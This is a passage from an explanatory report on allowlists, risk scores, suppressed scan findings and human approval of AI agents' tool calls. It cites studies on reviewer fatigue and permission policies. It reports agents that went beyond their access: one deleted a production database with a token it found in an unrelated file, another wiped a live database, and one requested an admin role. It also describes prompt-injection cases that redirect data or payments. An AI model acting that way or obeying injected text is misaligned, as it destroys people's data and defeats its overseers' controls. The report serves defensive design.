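| Multiplier | Halve the score | 6.6, run | 23.8, ask |
| Cap on the level | No higher than medium | 4.4, run | 7.9, run |
| Higher threshold | Ask above 15 instead of 10 | 13.2, run | 47.5, ask |
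| Written exception | A sentence about temporary tables | 13.2, reviewer decides | 47.5, reviewer decides |

Whether a call runs depends on the settings as well as the form of the adjustment. Subtracting 4.0 would bring the first call down to 9.2, and it would run. For a single decision, subtraction, multiplication and a higher threshold are interchangeable. Taking 5 off the score has the same effect as raising the threshold from 10 to 15, and halving the score has the same effect as raising the threshold to 20.

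Raising the threshold and applying a multiplier leave different scores in the log. With a higher threshold, the log shows that the harness allowed a deletion with a score of 13.2. With the multiplier, it shows 6.6, which is less than the 7.8 that the formula gives an ordinary write at the high level. Someone who sorts the log by score to find the riskiest actions would then see the write before the deletion. Any later calculation based on the score, such as a session total, also uses the lower number.

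The cap removes most of the difference between the two calls. The formula rates the first as high and the second as critical, but under the cap both start from the medium base of 2.0, and neither is sent to a person. An exemption goes further and treats all matching calls the same. Under the other numerical forms, a large enough score still triggers a question, provided the scorer detects what makes the call dangerous. This scorer wouldn't detect a colleague's work if someone added it to `tmp_import`.

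### Suppressed findings in static scans

A static score can fall without any change in how the agent operates. Suppose a scanner reports that `delete_records` is a privileged tool with no approval step, a finding that scores 49.0 under Trustabl's formula. The operator reviews the finding, decides the tool is meant to work this way, and adds it to the allowlist as intended. If the scanner applies the allowlist, the finding disappears from the next report, even though the agent still has the same tool, the same database account and no approval step.

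AgentShield's *Suppressions* documents one way to do this. AgentShield scans extensions for AI agents, and developers can suppress a single finding by its fingerprint, a code that identifies it. They must give a reason and can set an expiry date, after which the finding returns. Suppressions are intended for reviewed false positives and for real risks that someone has accepted. Both disappear from the results in the same way, so only the written reason shows which kind a finding was.

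The effect on a report can be large. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, that produced 680 findings. The scanner automatically classified 615 of them, or 90.4%, as likely false positives. Most of these concerned the privileges of extensions, which OpenClaw grants on purpose because it trusts its plugins. Filtering out the 615 leaves 65 findings, few enough for someone to read, including seven about code execution that deserved attention. But the filtering doesn't remove the privileges, so a faulty plugin could do as much damage as before.

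In some tools, simply having a policy may improve the score. Definable, a framework for building agents, has a security audit that starts at 100 points and deducts 20 for each critical finding and 5 for each warning, so a higher score is better. One of its checks flags dangerous tools that have no tool policy. If the audit checks only whether a policy exists, an operator could raise the score by 5 or 20 points with an allowlist that names every tool the agent already has, and the agent would keep all its abilities. An allowlist that left out `delete_records` would make the agent safer, because Definable blocks tools that aren't on the allowlist, but it might earn the same number of points.

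Overriding a finding can even give an agent more power. ServiceNow, a business software company, scans the descriptions of MCP tools for hidden instructions and automatically disables any tool that looks malicious. An administrator can override that decision and put the tool back into use, and later scans leave the override in place.

Suppressing a finding can also affect whether an agent goes into service, if a company uses the scanner to make that decision. In AgentShield, a finding can cause a project to fail its security policy unless the operator suppresses it. The operator's entry may then be what allows the agent to start deleting records.

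### Authorisation and damage

An allowlist entry records the operator's belief that certain actions are authorised. That belief, even if well founded, is about whether an action should happen, while most terms in a risk score measure what the action could do. An operator who halves the score for a deletion because it is authorised lowers the measured danger, even though the deletion could do as much damage as before.

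The expected loss from a call makes the difference clearer:

expected loss = p × q × L

Here p is the probability that the call is a mistake or an attack, q is the probability that such a call gets past the checks, and L is the damage if it does. An operator writes an allowlist entry because p seems low. The entry doesn't lower p or change L, but it raises q because fewer checks remain.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's deletions are wrong, that a wrong deletion costs the retailer £50,000, and that a person who reviews the calls catches half of the wrong ones. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × £50,000, or £250 per deletion. With an exemption, nobody reviews the calls, so the expected loss doubles to £500, yet the recorded score drops from 13.2 to nothing. The operator may reasonably accept the extra £250 to avoid being woken every night, but the lower score makes this trade of safety for convenience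 look like a gain in safety.

The same reasoning applies when the operator has good reason to think the damage would be small. If the harness saves a copy of each temporary table before emptying it, the copy reduces L with or without an allowlist entry. If the copying stops working, L rises again, but the entry doesn't change.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the two questions. It uses fixed rules to forbid what must never happen, and a risk score to determine whether an otherwise permitted action needs further approval or extra logging. A harness could keep the same separation in its records. When a call empties `tmp_import`, the harness would log a score of 13.2 and, in another field, the allowlist entry that let the call run without a request for approval.

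## When a lower score is justified

An allowlist entry raises the expected loss by the amount the removed check would have prevented. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how much the check catches and what resources it takes to run. Several studies from 2026 give an idea of both for the most common check, a person clicking "approve".

### What the operator knows

Operators often have information that isn't available to a scorer. The retailer knows that the nightly import rebuilds its temporary tables, but Pan and colleagues' formula can't distinguish them from the customers table. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak likewise write that a command run in the coding tool Cursor can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. By default, the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode treats only the user's current project as trusted, and Anthropic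 leaves users to list any other systems they trust.

Some of the missing information is a matter of judgement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions as three different reviewers: a cautious one, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Model personas are a rough substitute for people, but these personas disagreed mainly about how much risk to tolerate, which is for the operator to decide.

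Only some of this knowledge justifies a lower danger score. When Anthropic graded real sessions for harm from 0 to 10, it scored overwriting a scratch file as 0 and deleting rows from a production database as 7. A working backup can lower a deletion's score on that scale, but approving the deletion in advance doesn't.

### Attention and predictability

Routine prompts use up the attention reviewers need for dangerous calls. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer who could handle 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the harness requested approval for every action, compared with 42% when it requested approval for 64% of actions. The result depends on the fatigue Turan assumed, and Turan calls for a study of real reviewers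 to test it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also simulated tired reviewers, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. An allowlist entry for temporary tables meets this condition if the harness still requires approval for deletions from the customers table. An entry for `delete_records` as a whole would remove more prompts, but reviewers would no longer see any of the tool's deletions before they run.

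People who tire of prompts may also switch them all off. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and prompts that didn't show a command's effect on files played a part in 31. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week, users of AWS's coding tool Kiro started 13.4% of interactive command-line sessions with every tool trusted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex gave the agent full access or wrote rules that were far too broad. If users would otherwise turn off all prompts, a few narrow allowlist entries may be safer than always asking.

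A sandbox can reduce permission prompts without anyone approving particular actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works for commands that can run entirely inside the sandbox, but `delete_records` has to reach the retailer's real database.

Fixed rules are also predictable. An auditor can run an entry for names beginning with `tmp_` against a list of every table and see which ones it covers. A model's verdicts can vary. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five got different action labels on different runs. Gomes and McPeak looked for the same problem in Cursor's reviewing model, and took it as a sign of an unclear policy when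 the model sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked the same case. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that a model reviewer was often the only alternative to prompts, and that users had little or no control over it.

### What approval in advance cannot see

Even if an allowlist rule is predictable, the effect of a call it allows is not. For example, an entry for temporary tables still applies when a colleague has left work in `tmp_import`. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. Their decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. An operator can write the scope into an entry in advance, but can't tell whether a call fits the task until the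 agent makes it.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A harness that offers "always allow" after the tenth click could create a permanent rule from approvals the user gave only because they were tired.

A clean record cannot rule out a low rate of harm unless it is very long. Suppose the maintenance agent has emptied temporary tables 1,000 times without harm. If the true rate were 3 harmful calls in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 30,000 harmless calls, which would take 82 years at one call a night.

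That calculation assumes that future calls will resemble past ones, and they won't if somebody hijacks the agent. An attacker has good reason to steer the agent towards calls that run without approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to put the raw invoice rows in a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so an allowlist entry covering both would let the file go. Months of harmless use of that entry would not have revealed the risk.

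Companies that build automatic reviewers have the same problem with past data. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on artificial cases because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven of them.

People seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action, and a second decided only on those that a model referred to them. Each person in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, one of which was deletion. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask" and only 10 were "allow". For deletion, 29 of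 the 35 people chose "ask".

People with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in the rules group, 133 ran because a person said yes when asked and 15 ran under an "allow" rule, so pre-approval wasn't the main reason for the gap. For example, 17 of the 29 people whose own "ask" rule showed them a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet let it through, compared with 12 of 34 among those who reviewed every action. The protection from an "ask" rule therefore depends on how the person answers. The experiment can't establish that writing rules made people more lenient, since in the rules group only those who had chosen "ask" saw the prompts. It also had no real stakes.

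### How well people review prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls and got it 97.1% of the time, according to Giri and Raina.

These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, because even a careful reviewer will approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are safe. Codex's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, yet it denied 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. The contrast with plans isn't conclusive either, because someone may reject a safe plan in favour of a better one. To measure how much reviewers catch, an experimenter has to plant something dangerous.

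Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment on what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which it calls a classifier.

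The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
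| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline matches the fatigue that Turan assumed, except that real reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

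The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about, and they may have clicked faster than they would at work. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it leaves out how often people and the classifier would have stopped harmless ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why auto mode would become the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

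People catch destructive commands much more often when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. They knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Anthropic's experiment used different commands and people, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that many reviewers can recognise a destructive command but aren't looking for one after a run of harmless requests.

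The wording of the prompt matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
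| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. But the overall drop is large, which suggests that human review is weak partly because prompts leave out what the reviewer needs. A prompt that gave the table's name, the number of rows and the last person to write to the table might do better than one that showed only a call to `delete_records`, but it would take longer to read.

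Data from real work supports the same conclusion as the tester experiment, though less firmly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

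Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they aren't the rates of harm in ordinary use. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks. Some of the harm under manual approval may not come from careless clicking, because allow rules also let commands through in that mode, while auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was similar for people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) and for the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents,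 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. That difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents.

The survey data are self-reported, and the survey didn't ask about allowlists. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible. Some users may watch the agent work instead of studying each request, since 57% said they monitored its output and stepped in when necessary. But probably nobody is watching a maintenance agent at three in the morning, and few people check afterwards, since only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

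### The break-even test

An operator can weigh a check by comparing the loss it prevents with its cost. Skipping the check makes sense when

p × L × c < k

where p and L are the chance and cost of harm, as before, c is the share of harmful calls that the check would catch, and k is the cost of checking one call. The cost includes the time the check takes, the interruption, and any harmless calls it wrongly stops.

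Suppose a call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss without any check is $10 a call. The table below applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. Its last row uses the six commands out of 1,053 that people caught and the classifier missed.

| Check | Share caught | Loss prevented per call |
|---|---|---|
| A person, early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | $1.36 |
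| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 |
| The automatic check | 89% | $8.90 |
| A person in addition to the automatic check | 0.6% | $0.06 |

Volunteers in the prompt-wording study took about 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt, which costs 27 cents at $60 an hour. If an automatic review costs a cent and wrongly stops one call in 200, and each wrong stop costs somebody $20 of time to sort out, the automatic check costs 11 cents a call.

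On these figures, a prompt is worth having if it is the only check, because even a weak reviewer prevents $1.36 of loss for 27 cents. If the automatic check is already running, the prompt still costs 27 cents but prevents only another 6 cents of loss, so the operator can drop it. Weak human review doesn't justify exempting the call from the automatic check as well, which would save 11 cents and give up $8.90 of protection.

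The cost of an interruption can change the first of these results. If a prompt wakes an engineer at a cost of $50, a $1.36 benefit doesn't justify it, even when the prompt is the only check. The retailer would do better to add an automatic check or hold the deletion until morning than to let it run unchecked.

A full exemption can be justified when little is at stake. If the harness reliably saves a copy of each temporary table, restoring one might cost $20. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss is 2 cents a call. Even a perfect check could save no more than that, which is less than the check would cost. The exemption depends on these copies, so it should end if the copying stops working.

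When a mistake would be very expensive, a person may be worth keeping alongside the automatic check. If a mistake with the customers table would cost $10 million and the other figures stay the same, the expected loss is $1,000 a call, and the person's few extra catches are worth about $5.70 a call. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

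The formula treats each prompt separately, but every routine prompt makes the next one less useful. In the example, a person's review is worth $1.70 at the start of a session and 50 cents after 50 prompts. Asking about a harmless table therefore has a drawback that the formula leaves out, which is that the person gives a worse answer about a dangerous table later.

The test also uses averages, which can hide the risk of a disastrous loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $10, but the second could bankrupt the retailer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this with a decision rule that lets an agent proceed only if both the expected loss and the probability of a loss above a set limit are low enough. More checking is worthwhile only if the information it provides justifies its cost.

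An operator can measure its own catch rate instead of borrowing Anthropic's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer notices them. The retailer could occasionally show its engineers a request to empty the customers table, with the harness set never to run it, and count how many refuse. The chance of harm is harder to estimate. A few hundred nights without an incident are too few to tell whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and that difference alone changes the value of every check in the table tenfold.

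## Entries that cover more than was meant

The break-even test works only if the operator knows which calls an entry covers. For a temporary table with a saved copy, the expected loss was 2 cents a call, which made an exemption reasonable. Suppose the entry also matches the customers table, where a mistake would cost $10 million. If one matching call in a million emptied that table by mistake, the expected loss would rise to about $10 a call, and skipping an 11-cent automatic check would no longer make sense.

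### Four ways to approve too much

The operator of the maintenance agent wants to approve only deletions from temporary tables. Each entry below approves those deletions but also lets the agent empty the customers table.

| What the entry fails to limit | The entry | Why it covers the customers table |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | `delete_records` | It matches every call to the tool, whichever table the call names |
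| The pattern | `delete_records:table=*` | The operator used a wildcard to include a few temporary tables that lack the `tmp_` prefix |
| What the program does | Any Python script | The clean-up job is a Python script, but so is a script that deletes customers |
| The environment or account | `delete_records:table=customers`, written for a test database | The customers table in the test database is a temporary copy, but the agent now has a connection to the live database |

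Systems that remember an approval under the tool's name create entries of the first kind. A rule can be broader still if it covers one kind of consequence across all tools. "Delete something" was one of the four categories in Yan's experiment, and the simulated day included both deletions that the user's task required and deletions that went beyond it, so neither "allow" nor "never" could be right for all of them. Yan also built a program that uses a model to assign tools to categories based on their names, descriptions and input formats. Its action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69 of 100 tools, which were chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. A deletion tool with the wrong label could run under a rule that the user wrote for something else.

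A wildcard can stand for tools as well as arguments. In *Stop asking me*, a Claude Code user describes approving all the tools of a browser plugin with a single wildcard, and warns that such an entry allows more than reading. If the retailer approved every tool on its database server so that the agent could list tables, the entry would cover `delete_records` too.

General-purpose programs are harder to limit because it is hard to tell from their names what they will do. The same user points out that Google Cloud's command-line tool can read logs or change infrastructure, and that an approved build command runs whatever is in the current project's build script. If a Python script connects to the database directly, the harness never receives a `delete_records` call, so its rules for that tool don't apply.

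The last entry in the table is too broad, even though its argument pattern is as specific as it can be. If the connection is part of the server's settings, a call to empty `customers` looks the same for the test and production databases, so the entry allows both. The operator has to either tie the entry to an environment, perhaps with separate permission files for test and production, or give the agent an account that can't delete live data.

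Claude Code merges the allow lists from a user's personal settings, the project's settings and other files. If an engineer's personal settings approve `delete_records` by name, a project entry that approves it only for `tmp_` tables restricts nothing.

### Two agents with more access than they needed

In 2026, two agents destroyed live databases while working on something else. Both had access that extended beyond their tasks, and a broad allowlist entry can create the same danger. The published accounts don't mention an allowlist entry for either deletion, so neither case shows an allowlist failing.

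The first loss happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database.

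Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the mistake this one describes is common.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

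These narrower tokens limit where they can be used. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for a separate system for third-party apps. A token restricted to the production project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's data. An allowlist entry can have the same problem if it names the right database but allows too many actions.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, two days after the loss according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its dashboard. Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's approval settings the company used. The agent had written instructions against destructive actions, but only in its prompt.

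In the second loss, in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Antipov, drawing on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. This gave the agent broad permission in advance, though Antipov doesn't say what rules or settings the developer used.

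The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database that it can wipe and rebuild, and the agent gave it the live one. This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared completely because the agent's files were outdated and didn't include them. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources. An operator might easily have approved this command by name, since comparing two versions sounds harmless, but the damage came from the argument that told it which database to use.

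The PocketOS case also shows the limits of a carefully written entry. If the maintenance agent can run shell commands and finds a database password in a file, a tight rule for `delete_records` doesn't stop it from deleting customer records another way. *Stop asking me* makes a similar point about messages, which an agent might send through a dedicated tool, a shell command or a browser where the user is already signed in. Leaving the dedicated tool off the allowlist doesn't restrict the other two routes.

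Agents can also request too much access. Anthropic describes a case where a user asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode's reviewing model detected the mismatch.

### How broad rules spread

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python and Node, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, so a rule that allows the interpreter also allows any code the agent runs through it.

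Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had one that allowed almost anything. In the second, about 24% of all active users had such a rule. Broad rules are common either way, and Anthropic reports growth of roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

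Anthropic reports that 62% of users had also removed prompts in other ways, either by using the mode that bypasses permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. None of these figures measures how often a broad rule let a harmful command through.

*Stop asking me* describes how its author adopted a broad rule after trying to avoid one. During a software release, Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read some logs. The author built templates with more than 80 approved patterns and spent a week adjusting their punctuation and wildcards. Prompts still appeared for commands that joined several steps, so the author replaced the patterns with one rule that allowed any shell command and three that blocked particular deletions.

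One of the author's projects had also accumulated 226 one-off approvals, some containing access tokens. Replacing them with the broad rule took five minutes. Two weeks after switching to a six-line allowlist, the author again found more than 130 narrow entries in the file, left by prompts approved during other work.

The 80 patterns covered every Python and Node command, so by Anthropic's standard the list already allowed almost anything. Moving to a single broad rule may have changed less than the difference in length suggests.

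The author may also have misread the cause of the prompts. The author's later reading of the documentation suggests that the prompts may have come from one step, such as a change of folder, that needed its own permission. A narrow fix might have been enough, but a user who wants to finish a release has little reason to investigate, because the broad rule stops the prompts whatever their cause.

The author now acknowledges that three deny rules don't protect a cloud account or a database, but still prefers broad shell access for development work, with production deployments and outgoing messages decided separately. This can be reasonable if the agent's credentials enforce the separation. If the user merely intends it, the broad rule covers deployments as well.

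Security researchers have repeatedly got agents to take harmful actions through commands that users had approved. Docker describes one such case from January 2026.

Software can make broad rules less tempting by choosing a sensible scope when a user clicks "always allow". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode does this with a list of about 130 commands, generated by a language model. For each command, the list gives the number of words that identify an action. The number is two for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, so approving one `git commit` approves later commits but not every Git command.

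OpenCode otherwise allows most actions inside the project by default without asking, and it has no list of dangerous commands or model to assess risk. A harness could use the same method for `delete_records` by remembering the table along with the tool, though someone would have to specify which argument matters for each tool.

### Setting broad rules aside

When a user switches on auto mode, Claude Code drops allow rules that give blanket shell access, let an interpreter run anything, or let a package manager run scripts. Anthropic explains that if these rules stayed in place, the reviewing model would never see the commands most capable of causing damage. Anthropic based its list of dropped rules on real-world use and admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

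Auto mode drops allowlist entries that let the agent run arbitrary code, but an entry for `delete_records` doesn't do that, so it stays. A call to empty the customers table would match the entry and run without reaching the reviewing model. Cursor's *Run modes* describes a similar order, in which allowlisted calls run immediately and only some of the rest go to the reviewing model.

The protection also ends when the user leaves auto mode, because Claude Code keeps the broad rules in the settings file and applies them again in the new mode. A user who switches modes to review a delicate change by hand may get fewer questions than expected.

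Setting a rule aside helps only if the reviewer is accurate. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during real work, and the reviewing model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. This is the same mistake as writing an overly broad allowlist entry, except that the model makes it during the session and leaves no rule to inspect.

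### Limits on arguments and targets

A more direct remedy is to put the limits into the rule itself. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact recipient or a text pattern. The system applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

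Before a change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. The system accepts narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

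Suppose somebody changed the retailer's pattern from `tmp_*` to `*`. The solver would detect that the new policy allows a call on `customers` that the old one didn't, so the change would need approval. But if the pattern had been `*` from the start, the solver wouldn't have flagged it, because it compares policies only with each other and not with what the job requires.

The researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Rules based only on the user's request, with no later changes, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

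Shi and colleagues also compared their system with a filter that selects the tools a task needs but ignores their arguments. The filter let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks, because it had to either allow every use of a tool or remove it. The two defences differ in other ways too, but the result supports naming the table as well as the tool in the entry.

These benchmarks test prompt injection, so they don't show how much argument rules would help with ordinary errors, which are more common in public reports. The rules also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. The policy can still be too broad if the user's request is vague or the user approves an expansion by mistake.

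A fixed pattern can't always describe the right target. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500. A note planted in the transaction history tells the agent to pay Eve instead. A rule for the payment tool can't separate the two payments unless it lists every legitimate recipient in advance.

MetaPermit uses a model to answer five multiple-choice questions about each call, including whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. If the retailer asked to clear temporary tables, a `delete_records` call on the customers table should fail the question about arguments, even though `delete_records` is the right tool.

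When Ma and colleagues used the model Qwen3-235B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 26.49% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 62.37% to 50.13%. Completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33% on shopping tasks but rose from 65.18% to 77.11% on office tasks such as managing email and files. The system seems to work least well on open-ended tasks, where the user's request doesn't mention everything the agent will need to do.

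MetaPermit's decisions also varied when Ma and colleagues ran 50 cases 20 times each with another model. It gave the same decision every time in only 42% of the cases, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly. A fixed pattern such as `tmp_*` works better for a nightly job whose targets the retailer can name in advance, while a model's judgement is more useful when the right target depends on the request.

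### Testing how much the job needs

An operator may not know how far it can narrow an entry before the job stops working. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out, using the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The system extracts the permissions a file requests, runs a task with all of them, then repeats the task with one permission removed at a time. If the result passes the same tests without a permission, the task didn't need it.

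The system flagged all 314 malicious files in the researchers' evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Somebody has to write the tests independently of the file, because otherwise a malicious file's instructions could become part of the definition of success.

The retailer could use Aletheia's method, although Aletheia doesn't test allowlists. It could run the clean-up on a copy of the database, with the entry limited to `tmp_` tables and the harness set to refuse everything else. If the job still finished, it didn't need the wider entry that night, though a month-end clean-up might need more. The test would also mislead if another entry still covered the calls the retailer had tried to remove, which can easily happen when a harness merges several lists.

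### Blocking by default

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends that companies keep a registry of approved tools, recording the permissions and security boundaries of each, and block all others. With AWS's gateway alone, any agent that can reach the gateway can immediately use a newly added tool, so companies have to add a policy layer that refuses every tool they haven't explicitly permitted. AWS also warns against a registry that exists only as a document, because agents can still call unapproved tools.

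Default deny applies only to calls that no entry covers, so it can't correct an entry that covers too much. It also makes an entry that is too narrow more disruptive, because a legitimate call that matches no entry fails instead of waiting for approval. *Stop asking me* describes a Claude Code mode that works this way. The mode also stops the agent from asking the user questions, so a job can remain unfinished for lack of an answer. For the maintenance agent, an unfinished job would leave a few temporary tables in the database until morning, when an engineer could add the missing table to the entry.

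## Entries that outlive their reasons

An engineer who adds a table to the allowlist knows what the table holds that day. The entry stays in force afterwards, but it doesn't record the facts that made it reasonable. If those facts change while the entry still applies, it becomes stale, even if the operator made it as narrow as possible.

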